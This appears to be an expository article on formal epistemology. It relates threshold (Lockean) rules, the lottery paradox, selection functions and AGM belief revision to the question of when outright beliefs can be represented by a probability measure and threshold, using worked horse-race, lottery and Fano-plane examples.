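# Selection functions and threshold rules for belief, and when a probability lies behind them

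## Belief, probability and the lottery paradox

Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies rational belief with mathematical models, describes what a person thinks in two ways. One is a list of the claims she believes outright, such as that the shop is open and that her brother is in Lisbon. The other gives each claim a number, her degree of belief, so she might be 95% confident that the shop is open and 80% confident that her brother is in Lisbon. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, defines probabilism as the view that these degrees of belief should fit a probability distribution. Theorists who try to connect the two descriptions usually assume probabilism.

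Outright beliefs and probabilities seem to describe the same person at the same time, so they ought to be related. The obvious guess is that believing something outright means finding it probable enough. Threshold rules make this guess precise, but they soon run into problems. We can also ask the reverse question, whether any assignment of probabilities could have produced a person's outright beliefs, given only those beliefs.

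### Worlds, propositions and belief sets

In an example from *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014), three horses run a race and exactly one wins. Horse 1 wins in world ω₁, horse 2 in ω₂ and horse 3 in ω₃, and Ω is the set of all three worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a world in this sense settles only the features that matter in the context, so a difference in the colour of a jockey's cap does not create another world.

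A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "Horse 1 or horse 3 wins" is {ω₁, ω₃}. Logic can then be expressed in terms of sets: "and" is intersection, "or" is union, "not" is the complement in Ω, and A entails B when every world in A is also in B. The empty set is the contradiction, true in no world, and Ω is true in every world. This treatment is idealised because two sentences true in the same worlds count as one proposition, so the agent in the model never overlooks a logical equivalence, though real people often do.

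An agent's belief set is the collection of propositions she believes outright. It is closed under logic when it contains everything that its members together entail. This means that if she believes A, she believes anything weaker than A, and if she believes A and believes B, she believes "A and B". For example, a bettor's belief set is closed if she believes only that horse 3 will lose, {ω₁, ω₂}, and the trivial proposition Ω. Her strongest belief is the smallest set of worlds she believes, here {ω₁, ω₂}. With finitely many worlds, every closed belief set has a strongest belief, which is the intersection of all the beliefs. It entails all the others, so it determines the whole belief set. An agent's beliefs are consistent when at least one world makes all of them true.

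A second bettor believes that horse 3 will lose and that horse 2 will lose, but has no view on whether horse 1 will win. His belief set contains {ω₁, ω₂}, {ω₁, ω₃} and Ω but not {ω₁}, so it is not closed. Most people would say that he has failed to infer what follows from his two beliefs together.

### Probabilities and conditioning

A probability measure P on a finite set Ω of worlds gives each world a non-negative number, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers for its worlds. Van Eijck and Renne set the horses' chances at 3:2:1, so horses 1, 2 and 3 win with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and "horse 1 or horse 3 wins" has probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

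Evidence enters by conditioning. On learning a proposition E of positive probability, the agent throws out the worlds outside E and scales up the rest until they sum to 1 again:

P(A | E) = P(A ∩ E) / P(E).

If we learn that horse 1 lost, then E is {ω₂, ω₃}, which has probability 1/2. Conditioning on E raises the probability that horse 2 won from 1/3 to 2/3, and the probability that horse 3 won from 1/6 to 1/3. Horse 2 is still twice as likely to have won as horse 3, because conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two worlds in E.

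### The Lockean thesis

The safest rule is that a person believes a proposition only if she gives it probability 1. She can then believe the conjunction of any of her beliefs, since a conjunction of certainties is itself certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts three objections that Roorda raised to this rule in 1995. First, I can fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th President of the United States and still be surer that he either was or was not a president, but the rule would make this difference irrational. Second, someone who gave the claim about the 13th President probability 1 should stake a million dollars on it to win one dollar. Third, conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so no evidence could dislodge a belief.

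Foley (1993) proposed that it is rational to believe a proposition when its probability reaches some threshold t short of certainty. He called this the Lockean thesis, after similar-sounding remarks in Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. In the form used here, the agent believes exactly the propositions with P(A) ≥ t. (Van Eijck and Renne require the probability to exceed the threshold, which makes a difference only when a proposition's probability is exactly t.) Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* that t must be above one half if the agent is never to believe both a proposition and its negation. The strong version of the thesis applies a single threshold to everyone in every context, while the weak version lets it vary with the person or the context.

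A Lockean agent who believes A also believes everything A entails, because a weaker proposition contains every world the stronger one does and so is at least as probable. But she need not believe the conjunction of two propositions she believes, as an example with three horses shows. Suppose the threshold t is 0.6. "Horse 3 loses" has probability 5/6 and "horse 2 loses" has probability 2/3, so she believes both. Their conjunction, "horse 1 wins", has probability only 1/2, so, like the second bettor, she does not believe it.

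Her beliefs can at least all be true, since horse 1 may win. In a lottery even that goes.

### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

According to Makinson's *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting of the Association for Symbolic Logic in 1959 and published it in a 1961 book. Kyburg's 1970 version has a million tickets, but a thousand are enough.

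Suppose exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets wins, and each has the same chance. There are then 1,000 possible worlds, one for each ticket that could win, and each world has probability 0.001. Let the threshold for belief be 0.99.

1. "Ticket 1 loses" is true in 999 worlds, so its probability is 0.999. That reaches the threshold, and the agent believes it.
2. The same reasoning applies to ticket 2, ticket 3 and every other ticket. She believes of each one that it will lose.
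3. She also believes that some ticket will win, which has probability 1.
4. Closure under conjunction now tells her to combine her beliefs. "Tickets 1 and 2 both lose" has probability 0.998, which is harmless. In general "the first k tickets all lose" has probability 1 − k/1000. At k = 10 that is 0.99, just enough. At k = 11 it is 0.989, and the Lockean thesis forbids a belief that closure demands.
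5. If she follows closure anyway, she ends at k = 1000: no ticket wins. No world makes that true. She believes a contradiction.

Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents the paradox as a clash between the Lockean thesis and two other principles: that one may believe the conjunction of any two things one may believe, and that one may never believe an explicit contradiction.

If she sticks to the Lockean thesis and stops at step 4, she never believes a contradiction, because a contradiction has probability 0, but her beliefs cannot all be true. A hundred of them are enough to produce the inconsistency: "the winner is not among tickets 1 to 10", "the winner is not among tickets 11 to 20", and so on up to 1,000, each with probability 0.99. Ninety-nine beliefs would be too few. Each has at most a 0.01 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most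 0.99, which leaves at least a 0.01 chance that they are all true. A higher threshold therefore increases the number of beliefs needed to produce an inconsistency but does not remove it.

Raising the threshold does not avoid the paradox in general either. For any t below 1, there is a lottery large enough that each ticket's chance of losing reaches t; at 0.9999 it takes 10,000 tickets. Flaminio and colleagues show that with n equally likely worlds, the Lockean belief set is closed only when t is greater than (n − 1)/n. For the thousand tickets, that means a threshold above 0.999. An agent with so strict a standard has closed beliefs only because she believes nothing about the draw except that some ticket wins. A defender of the weak Lockean thesis can raise the threshold whenever a lottery comes up, but a defender of the strong thesis cannot.

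Kyburg concluded that the conjunction principle must be rejected or at least qualified, and he called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis". He objected to the suggestion that people should believe only what is certain, since they would then have almost no beliefs about the world around them. Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 raises a similar problem without any numbers, in which an author believes each statement in her book but also believes, as her preface admits, that at least one of them is mistaken.

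Others have tried to keep conjunction by making an exception for lotteries. Douven proposed in 2002 that high probability suffices for belief unless the proposition belongs to a self-undermining set, in which every member is highly probable but none remains so given all the rest. Lottery beliefs form such a set, since if 999 of the 1,000 tickets lose, the last one must win. But an argument Korb gave in 1992 shows that any belief short of certainty also belongs to such a set. Suppose the belief is that the post office is open. For each ticket, there is a claim "either the post office is closed or this ticket loses". All thousand claims are highly probable, and together they entail that the post office is closed, because some ticket wins. And if the post office is open and 999 of the claims hold, the remaining one is false. The thousand claims and the belief about the post office therefore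 form a self-undermining set, so the exception rules out that belief too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven and Williamson later extended this kind of argument to a whole class of similar proposals.

Anyone who wants closure therefore needs to use the threshold differently. Hannes Leitgeb's stability rule is one attempt to do this. It requires the strongest belief to keep its high probability under new evidence consistent with it.

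### From probabilities to beliefs, and back

Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses the term "acceptance rule" for any function that takes an agent's probabilities and returns her outright beliefs, perhaps with a threshold set in advance. The Lockean thesis gives such a rule if one drops the demand for closure. To apply the rule, one writes down the probability measure, adds up the probabilities of the worlds where a proposition is true, and compares the sum with the threshold t.

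Buchak (2014) challenges rules of this kind with an example in which a bus has hit a parked car overnight. In one version, the only evidence is that the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, two companies run equally many buses, and a witness who is 90% reliable reports that the bus was blue. The probability that a blue bus hit the car is 0.9 in both versions, yet only the witness's report seems to justify outright belief. If so, belief depends on the type of evidence as well as the probability, and no function of probabilities alone can capture it. This objection applies to every acceptance rule, including the stability rule.

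The problem of representation runs in the opposite direction, from beliefs to probabilities. Given a rule and a threshold, a belief set is representable if at least one probability measure would produce exactly those beliefs, and the problem is to determine when this happens. The second bettor's beliefs are representable under the Lockean thesis at threshold 0.6, since the 3:2:1 measure yields them, as does a measure that gives the horses 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Representation shows that the beliefs could have come from probabilities of a certain kind, but not which probabilities, or that the person has any.

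Suppose someone believes of each of the three horses that it will lose, and believes nothing stronger, as in a lottery with three tickets. She cannot be a Lockean with threshold 0.7. Her three beliefs are {ω₁, ω₂}, {ω₁, ω₃} and {ω₂, ω₃}. Each world is in exactly two of them, so their probabilities add up to 2 under any measure, whereas three probabilities of at least 0.7 would add up to at least 2.1. She can be a Lockean with threshold 0.6, since equal chances for the three horses then produce exactly her beliefs.

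The second direction matters because the thesis also restricts beliefs alone, and we can check those restrictions without asking a person for her probabilities. In the horse example, at threshold 0.7, nobody may believe of each of three horses that it will lose while believing that one of them will win. A representation theorem gives a complete list of such restrictions. It states that the rule's output always meets these conditions, and that any beliefs meeting them come from some probability measure. The second part is usually harder to prove. Van Eijck and Renne, building on earlier work by Wolfgang Lenzen, gave such conditions in 2014 for probability above one half, and left every other threshold open. Mierzewski proves a theorem of this type for the stability rule.

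In practice, people can often report what they believe but seldom what probability they assign. Gilbert Harman suspected that almost all explicit beliefs are yes-or-no, and that their varying strengths show up only in how hard they would be to give up. Whether or not he was right, plans for giving up beliefs carry information that a list of present beliefs lacks. Suppose the second bettor adds that, on hearing horse 1 had lost, he would believe that horse 2 had won. At threshold 0.6, he must give horse 2 at least one and a half times the probability of horse 3. The 3:2:1 measure meets this condition, but the one with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 does not. A selection function records what someone would believe given each possible piece of evidence, so a probability measure must meet far more conditions to fit it than to fit present beliefs alone.

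## How a selection function records beliefs and plans for changing them

Two bettors with the same beliefs today may have different plans for changing them. Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I: The AGM Theory*, points out that to model conditional beliefs or repeated revisions, a theory needs more than the propositions an agent believes now.

A selection function σ contains the missing information. It assigns to each proposition E a set of worlds σ(E), the ones the agent would leave open after learning E and nothing else. These worlds must all belong to E, σ(E) ⊆ E, because she accepts what she learns. σ(E) must contain at least one world whenever E does, because otherwise she would believe a contradiction.

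Since σ(E) is her strongest belief after learning E, she believes H given E exactly when σ(E) ⊆ H. Learning Ω gives her no new information, so σ(Ω) is her strongest current belief. Here is a complete selection function for a bettor who currently believes only that horse 3 will lose, along with its consequences.

| What she learns | E | σ(E) | Her strongest belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {ω₁, ω₂, ω₃} | {ω₁, ω₂} | Horse 3 loses |
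| Horse 3 loses | {ω₁, ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} | Horse 3 loses |
| Horse 2 loses | {ω₁, ω₃} | {ω₁} | Horse 1 wins |
| Horse 1 loses | {ω₂, ω₃} | {ω₂} | Horse 2 wins |
| Horse 1 wins | {ω₁} | {ω₁} | Horse 1 wins |
| Horse 2 wins | {ω₂} | {ω₂} | Horse 2 wins |
| Horse 3 wins | {ω₃} | {ω₃} | Horse 3 wins |

In the third row she combines the news with a belief she already has. In the last row the news contradicts that belief, so she drops it. The table also covers news that arrives in stages. If she learns E and then F, and the two are compatible, we can look up E ∩ F, just as conditioning on E and then on F gives the same result as conditioning on E ∩ F.

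Selection functions describe only agents whose beliefs are closed under logic. That leaves out many Lockean agents, including the earlier bettor who believed that horse 2 would lose and that horse 3 would lose, but not that horse 1 would win.

### The Ramsey test and Stalnaker's conditionals

The test "σ(E) ⊆ H" goes back to a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Stalnaker (1968) extended in *A Theory of Conditionals*. Stalnaker imagines a survey that asks whether it is true that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the Vietnam War. To answer, you add the "if" clause hypothetically to your beliefs, adjust your other beliefs as far as consistency requires, and see whether you then believe the rest of the sentence. Ramsey's suggestion covered only people with no opinion about the "if" clause. Someone who thinks the clause is false must first give up some beliefs,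 and there is usually more than one way to do so. A selection function specifies in advance which way the agent would choose.

Stalnaker himself wanted to know when conditionals are true, and his selection function does a slightly different job. It takes an antecedent and a starting world, and it returns the one world where the antecedent holds and which otherwise differs least from the starting world. The conditional is true if its consequent holds there. He imposes four conditions:

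1. The antecedent is true in the selected world.
2. The function returns an "absurd world", in which contradictions hold, only if the antecedent is impossible.
3. If the antecedent is already true in the starting world, the function returns the starting world.
4. If B is true in the world selected for B′, and B′ is true in the world selected for B, the two selected worlds are the same.

The first two correspond to the restrictions on σ above. The fourth also has a counterpart for beliefs, namely that if σ(A) ⊆ B and σ(B) ⊆ A, then σ(A) = σ(B). If σ picked a single world, the agent would have an opinion on every question whatever she learned, which is too demanding for beliefs. The bettor in the table has no opinion on whether horse 1 or horse 2 will win, so σ has to return a set of worlds.

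Economists use functions of the same form. A choice function gives, for each menu, the options a person would be willing to take. In the theory of revealed preference, economists ask whether some ranking of the options could explain her choices. If we treat menus as evidence and options as worlds, we can ask whether some ranking of worlds could explain her beliefs. Hans Rott developed this parallel between choice and belief change at length in his 2001 book *Change, Choice and Inference*.

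### Six rules and three systems

Extra evidence can undo a belief. In one of Stalnaker's examples, we accept that a match would light if someone struck it, but not that it would light if it had soaked in water overnight and someone struck it. For selection functions, this means that σ(A) ⊆ C does not guarantee σ(A ∩ B) ⊆ C. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, and much of their work on it concerns which weaker guarantees still hold. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, grouped candidate guarantees into systems for statements of the form "if A, normally B", which we can read here as "given A, the agent believes B".

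| Rule | In words | Condition on σ |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Given A, she believes A. | σ(A) ⊆ A |
| And | If she believes B given A, and C given A, she believes "B and C" given A. | Holds for every σ |
| Cut | If she believes B given A, and C given "A and B", she believes C given A. | If σ(A) ⊆ B, then σ(A) ⊆ σ(A ∩ B) |
| Cautious Monotonicity | If she believes B given A, and C given A, she believes C given "A and B". | If σ(A) ⊆ B, then σ(A ∩ B) ⊆ σ(A) |
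| Or | If she believes C given A, and C given B, she believes C given "A or B". | σ(A ∪ B) ⊆ σ(A) ∪ σ(B) |
| Rational Monotonicity | If she believes C given A, and does not disbelieve B given A, she believes C given "A and B". | If σ(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then σ(A ∩ B) ⊆ σ(A) |

The condition on σ follows from the verbal rule when C is the strongest proposition to which the rule applies. For Or, this is σ(A) ∪ σ(B). The agent believes it given A and also given B, so the rule requires her to believe it given "A or B".

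Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor defend Cut and Cautious Monotonicity with an example about a racehorse called Fireball. Suppose we expect rain tonight, and we think that if it rains, Fireball should win tomorrow. By Cut, we should expect Fireball to win. Now suppose instead that we expect both that it will rain and that Fireball will win. By Cautious Monotonicity, we should still expect Fireball to win after it rains. Together the two rules mean that learning something you expected leaves your expectations unchanged: if σ(A) ⊆ B, then σ(A ∩ B) = σ(A).

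Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor point out that Cut and Cautious Monotonicity both fail if "given A, she believes B" means only that P(B | A) exceeds some threshold below 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.75. If rain has probability 0.8, and Fireball wins with probability 0.8 in the rain and never wins on dry ground, then the overall chance of a win is only 0.64, so Cut fails. Cautious Monotonicity fails if rain again has probability 0.8 and Fireball wins with probability 0.8 overall, but loses only in the rain. The chance of a win given rain is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which does not exceed the threshold.

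The Or rule is a form of reasoning by cases. Say the party will be great if John comes, and also if Cathy comes. Then we should expect a great party when we hear that at least one of them is coming. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor accept the rule but describe a reading on which it fails. Suppose "given A" means "if A were all I knew", and suppose I would normally not know whether some claim is true. Knowing that it is true would be unusual, and so would knowing that it is false, and I might draw the same conclusion in both cases. But knowing only that it is either true or false is not unusual, so I would not draw that conclusion. They reply that this reading hides an "I know that" in the condition, and that we should write it out. This reply is less helpful for selection functions, because σ(E) describes what the agent would believe if she came to know E.

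Rational Monotonicity strengthens Cautious Monotonicity by requiring an agent to keep her beliefs when she learns anything she had left open, even if she did not expect it. Consider a bettor who finds horse 1 clearly more plausible as the winner than horse 2 but cannot compare horse 3 with either. She leaves open that horse 1 or horse 3 will win, so she believes that horse 2 will lose. Then she hears that horse 1 has lost. Since she cannot compare horses 2 and 3, she now leaves both open and gives up her belief that horse 2 will lose. Rational Monotonicity forbids this because she had never ruled out that horse 1 would lose. The rule is more controversial than Cautious Monotonicity because it is not obvious that she has made a mistake.

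System C consists of Reflexivity, Cut and Cautious Monotonicity, plus two rules that every selection function obeys: logically equivalent evidence leads to the same beliefs, and the agent believes whatever her beliefs entail. Together, these five rules imply the rule And. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor regard C as the minimum for anything that deserves to be called a logic. System P adds Or to C, and they think any good system of nonmonotonic reasoning should obey all its rules. System R adds Rational Monotonicity to P.

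### Ranking the worlds by plausibility

A full table for a selection function on n worlds has 2ⁿ − 1 rows, or 1,023 for ten worlds. It would be much easier to rank the worlds once, from most to least plausible, and let σ(E) be the set of highest-ranked worlds in E. The bettor's table above comes from a ranking in which ω₁ and ω₂ tie for first and ω₃ is below them.

A ranking of this kind, with ties allowed, is a total preorder: it compares every two worlds, and if u is at least as plausible as v and v is at least as plausible as w, then u is at least as plausible as w. Few selection functions come from such a ranking. Even with three worlds, only 13 of the 189 possible tables do. The total is 189 because the three single-world rows allow one selection each, the three pairs allow three non-empty selections each, and Ω allows seven, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 7.

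Those 13 are exactly the ones that fit AGM, the standard theory of belief revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it grew out of Alchourrón and Makinson's studies of how legal codes change and Gärdenfors's work on conditionals, which the three combined in a 1985 paper. Two of its postulates matter most here:

- **Inclusion.** After learning E, the agent believes nothing beyond what her old beliefs and E together entail. In terms of σ, σ(Ω) ∩ E ⊆ σ(E).
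- **Preservation.** If she did not disbelieve E, she keeps all her old beliefs. In terms of σ, if σ(Ω) ∩ E ≠ ∅, then σ(E) ⊆ σ(Ω).

So if she learns something she had left open, she adds it to her beliefs, and σ(E) = σ(Ω) ∩ E. If E contradicts her beliefs, σ(Ω) ∩ E is empty and neither postulate restricts what she believes after learning E. The full theory therefore includes supplementary postulates, which apply the same idea to what she would believe after any earlier evidence A: if σ(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then σ(A ∩ B) = σ(A) ∩ B.

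A ranking guarantees this equation. Suppose some of the highest-ranked worlds in A also lie in B. Nothing in A outranks them, so nothing in A ∩ B does either, and they are among the highest-ranked worlds there. Any other highest-ranked world in A ∩ B must tie with them, so it is also among the highest-ranked in A. This second step requires the ranking to be total. For the bettor who could not compare horse 3 with the others, ω₂ joined ω₃ at the top of {ω₂, ω₃} without being at the top of Ω.

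The equation combines two familiar conditions. The first, σ(A ∩ B) ⊆ σ(A) whenever σ(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, is Rational Monotonicity. The second, σ(A) ∩ B ⊆ σ(A ∩ B), is Inclusion with A in place of Ω, and it is equivalent to Or. To derive Or from it, take a world selected from A ∪ B. That world lies in A or in B, so the second condition places it in σ(A) or σ(B). Mierzewski notes this link between Inclusion and Or, but it requires Inclusion to hold for every A, not just for Ω. If an agent is certain enough that a fourth horse will win, she can satisfy Inclusion at Ω and still violate Or in her plans for the case where that horse loses.

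A selection function therefore satisfies the full AGM theory exactly when it obeys system R. Lehmann and Magidor (1992) proved in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that the relations obeying R are those that come from ranked models. So every ranking yields AGM revision, and with finitely many worlds every AGM revision plan comes from a ranking. We can read the ranking off the table, since ω is at least as plausible as v exactly when σ({ω, v}) contains ω.

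Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, represented the same structure as a system of spheres. The innermost sphere contains the worlds the agent leaves open now, and each larger sphere adds the next most plausible ones. When she learns E, she goes to the smallest sphere that overlaps E and keeps only the worlds in the overlap. The bettor in the table has two spheres, {ω₁, ω₂} and Ω, and she would go to the outer one only if she learned that horse 3 had won. *On An Error In Grove's Proof* points out a mistake in Grove's argument that spheres satisfy the AGM postulates and gives two ways to repair it.

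In *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, Peppas and Williams (1995) name spheres and epistemic entrenchment as the two principal constructions of AGM revision. Epistemic entrenchment ranks the agent's beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone forced to choose should generally give up a belief about a single fact before a belief in a law of nature.

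The 1985 paper took another route and used the term "selection function" in a different sense. Suppose a bettor believes that horse 1 will win and then learns that it has lost. Before she can accept the news, she has to give up the beliefs that conflict with it. She could retreat to "horse 1 or horse 2 wins" or to "horse 1 or horse 3 wins", each of which gives up as little as possible. AGM's selection function picks the best of these retreats, and she keeps the beliefs they have in common. Then she adds the evidence. She now believes that horse 2 won if the function picked only the first retreat, and has no opinion between horses 2 and 3 if it picked both. Each minimal retreat adds exactly one world to those she considers possible, so selecting among retreats is equivalent to selecting worlds from E.

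### When a comparison of worlds lies behind a selection

A total ranking is a lot to ask of anyone. A weaker demand is that there should be some relation of one world "beating" another, such that σ(E) contains the worlds in E that no world in E beats. The relation must be asymmetric, meaning that two worlds never beat each other, but it may leave worlds uncompared and need not be transitive. Mierzewski cites a 1989 theorem by Johan van Benthem that characterises the selection functions of this type. For all X and Y:

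1. σ(X) ⊆ X.
2. σ(X ∪ Y) ⊆ σ(X) ∪ σ(Y).
3. σ(X) ∩ σ(Y) ⊆ σ(X ∪ Y).

σ must also select something from every set of one or two worlds, which the definition used here already ensures. Otherwise, a function that never selected anything would pass all three conditions. No asymmetric relation could produce that function, because nothing beats a world in a set by itself, so that world would be selected.

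To prove this, say that v beats ω when σ({v, ω}) leaves out ω. The two worlds cannot beat each other, because then σ({v, ω}) would be empty. If σ selects ω from a larger set, then by conditions 1 and 2 it also selects ω from every pair in that set containing ω, so nothing in the set beats ω. Conversely, if nothing in the set beats ω, then σ selects ω from each of those pairs, and by condition 3 from their union, which is the whole set.

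Condition 1 is Reflexivity. It excludes a bettor who hears that horse 1 has lost and goes on believing that it won.

Condition 3 excludes someone who would leave ω₁ open against either rival alone but rule it out when both are present. For example, suppose the three horses have chances of 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36, and a bettor ignores any horse whose chance is below 0.3. With all three in contention, she ignores horse 1. If she learns that one of the others has lost, horse 1's chance rises to about 0.44 and she considers it again. Her selections obey every rule of system P, so obeying P does not guarantee that selections come from a relation between worlds. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor allow for such cases by letting one world appear several times in the order. If ω₂ beats one copy of ω₁ and ω₃ beats another, then ω₁ is ruled out only when both rivals are present.

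The three conditions do not guarantee the rules of P either, because the relation need not be transitive. Suppose ω₁ beats ω₂ and ω₂ beats ω₃, but neither ω₁ nor ω₃ beats the other. Only ω₁ is unbeaten, so the bettor believes that horse 1 will win. Then she learns that horse 2 has lost, as she expected. Now nothing beats ω₃, so she no longer believes that horse 1 won, which violates Cautious Monotonicity.

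Condition 2 is the Or rule. It excludes a bettor who leaves open ω₁ and ω₂, learns that horse 3 has lost, and then rules out ω₂. She is like a diner who would order the fish from a menu of fish, steak and soup, but refuses it once the soup has sold out. Removing the soup can't make another dish better than the fish. An agent who follows the stability rule can revise her beliefs in this way, so no order on the worlds can reproduce all of that rule's selections.

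## When one set of beliefs fits a probability and a threshold

A person's beliefs might have a ranking of the worlds behind them, or a probability measure with a threshold. The easiest case in which to look for a measure and threshold is a single belief set, without any plans for revising it. Given everything a person believes, is there a measure P and a threshold t such that she believes exactly the propositions A with P(A) ≥ t?

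If an agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, some probability and threshold always fit them. Suppose her strongest belief contains n worlds. We can give each of them probability 1/n, give every other world probability 0, and set the threshold at 1. A proposition then reaches the threshold exactly when it contains all n worlds, which is also when she believes it.

The question is harder for people who do not combine their beliefs, such as the bettor who thinks that horse 2 will lose and that horse 3 will lose, but does not think that horse 1 will win. We can assume only that they believe Ω, do not believe the contradiction, and believe anything that follows from a single one of their beliefs (closure under weakening). Every Lockean agent with a threshold above 0 meets these conditions.

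### Balanced lists

Five horses run a race. A bettor believes that the winner is horse 1, 2 or 5, and also that it is horse 3, 4 or 5. She believes whatever follows from either of these alone, and nothing else. So she does not believe that the winner is horse 1, 3 or 5, or that it is horse 2, 4 or 5.

No measure and threshold could produce these beliefs. In the sum of the probabilities of {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 5}, horse 5 counts twice and the others count once. The same is true of {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}, so the two sums are equal. But for any threshold t, the probabilities of the two propositions she believes must add up to at least 2t, and those of the two she does not believe must add up to less than 2t.

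The argument works for lists of any length. Call two lists of propositions balanced if they are equally long and every world occurs equally often in both. A proposition may appear on a list more than once. If X₁, …, Xₘ and Y₁, …, Yₘ are balanced, then

P(X₁) + … + P(Xₘ) = P(Y₁) + … + P(Yₘ)

for every measure P, because each world contributes its probability the same number of times on each side. An agent who believed every X and none of the Ys would need the left side to be at least mt and the right side to be less than mt. So no list of propositions that a Lockean agent believes can balance an equally long list of propositions that she does not believe.

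Van Eijck and Renne give a version that looks stronger. If every world occurs at least as often among the Ys as among the Xs, then an agent who believes every X must believe at least one Y. The two versions are equivalent for beliefs closed under weakening. If some world occurs less often among the Xs, then at least one X lacks it. Adding the world to that X makes it weaker, so the agent still believes it, and we can keep adding worlds until each occurs equally often in both lists.

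### Weights, quotas and trades

If we are free to choose the threshold, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If a belief set is closed under weakening, contains Ω but not the contradiction, and has no list of members that balances an equally long list of non-members, then some measure and threshold produce exactly that set. The proof uses a theorem on linear inequalities to show that if no suitable measure exists, there must be a pair of balanced lists.

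This result is better known as a theorem about voting. A simple voting game consists of a set of voters and a list of winning coalitions, where adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The game is weighted if we can give each voter a number of votes and set a quota so that a coalition wins exactly when its votes reach the quota. If we read worlds as voters and beliefs as winning coalitions, a weighted game is a Lockean belief set. Dividing the voters' votes and the quota by the total number of votes gives the probabilities and the threshold.

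Alan Taylor and William Zwicker call a game trade robust if no exchange of members among winning coalitions can turn all of them into losing ones, and proved that the trade-robust games are exactly the weighted ones. The beliefs about the five horses fail this test, since trading voter 2 for voter 3 would turn both {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 5} into losing coalitions. Researchers on switching circuits know the same theorem as "asummability", for devices that switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. Mierzewski extends the connection to many voting games that must share one set of weights.

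Trades between two coalitions do not reveal every failure. Suppose a coin is hidden in one of nine numbered boxes, arranged in a magic square with rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8. Box n contains the coin with probability (100 + n)/945. The numbers in each row, column and diagonal sum to 15, so each such line contains the coin with probability 1/3. No other set of boxes has exactly that probability.

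Suppose an agent believes everything with a probability above 2/3. Among the propositions with probability exactly 2/3, she believes of each column and each diagonal that the coin is not in it, but she does not believe this of any row. Each box lies outside two columns and two rows, so under any measure the probabilities of the three column propositions have the same sum as those of the three row propositions. No measure can therefore make every column proposition more probable than every row proposition, so none produces her beliefs exactly.

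Yet no lists of length two reveal the problem. Balanced lists have the same total probability, so every proposition on them would need a probability of exactly 2/3. The two beliefs on one list would then each exclude a column or diagonal, and the two missing beliefs on the other would each exclude a row. At least one row would be excluded by neither missing belief, so each of its boxes would occur in both. But every column and every diagonal contains a box from that row, so at least one of the two beliefs would lack such a box, and the lists cannot balance. Taylor and Zwicker used larger magic squares to show that no fixed length is enough for every voting game.

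### Seven worlds and seven lines

Van Eijck and Renne adapt a more striking example from a 1979 paper by Walley and Fine. The example uses the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points and seven lines. Here the points are seven horses, a to g, and each line is a set of three horses.

| Line | Its negation |
|---|---|
| a, b, g | c, d, e, f |
| a, c, e | b, d, f, g |
| a, d, f | b, c, e, g |
| b, c, f | a, d, e, g |
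| b, d, e | a, c, f, g |
| c, d, g | a, b, e, f |
| e, f, g | a, b, c, d |

Each horse is on three lines, any two horses share exactly one line, and any two lines share exactly one horse. A bettor believes a proposition if and only if it contains a whole line. For instance, she believes that the winner is a, b or g, and that it is a, b, c or g, but she does not believe that it is a, b or c.

Her beliefs look orderly in several ways. She never believes both a proposition and its negation, because each would have to contain a line and any two lines share a horse. She also always believes one of the two, because one of them contains at most three horses. If those horses form a line, she believes that they include the winner. Suppose instead that they are three horses that do not form a line. Each horse is on three lines and each pair shares one, so together they touch 3 × 3 − 3 = 6 lines. The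 seventh line lies among the other four horses, so she believes that the winner is one of those four. If there are fewer than three horses, even more lines lie among the others, so she again believes that the winner is one of the others.

Even so, no probability measure fits her beliefs at any threshold. Each horse is on three of the seven lines, so the lines' probabilities of containing the winner add up to 3, and at least one line has a probability of at most 3/7. She believes that this line contains the winner but does not believe the negation, which has a probability of at least 4/7. To fit both, a threshold would have to be at most 3/7 and also above 4/7, which is impossible.

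A trade between two lines is enough to show that no measure fits exactly. Exchanging b for c between {a, b, g} and {a, c, e} gives {a, c, g} and {a, b, e}, neither of which contains a line. The argument from all seven lines also shows that every measure misses by at least 1/7.

### When the threshold is fixed

So far we could choose any threshold that worked. Someone who believes of each of three horses that it will lose can be a Lockean at threshold 0.6 but not at 0.7. Balanced lists are not enough to distinguish these thresholds, so we need lists of different lengths.

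Suppose an agent with threshold t believes each of m propositions and does not believe any of n others, where n is at least 1. The probabilities of the first group add up to at least mt and those of the second to less than nt, so the first total minus the second is greater than (m − n)t. This difference equals the probability-weighted average, across worlds, of the number of true propositions in the first group minus the number in the second. In at least one world, the difference in the number of truths is at least as large as this average, so it is greater than (m − n)t.

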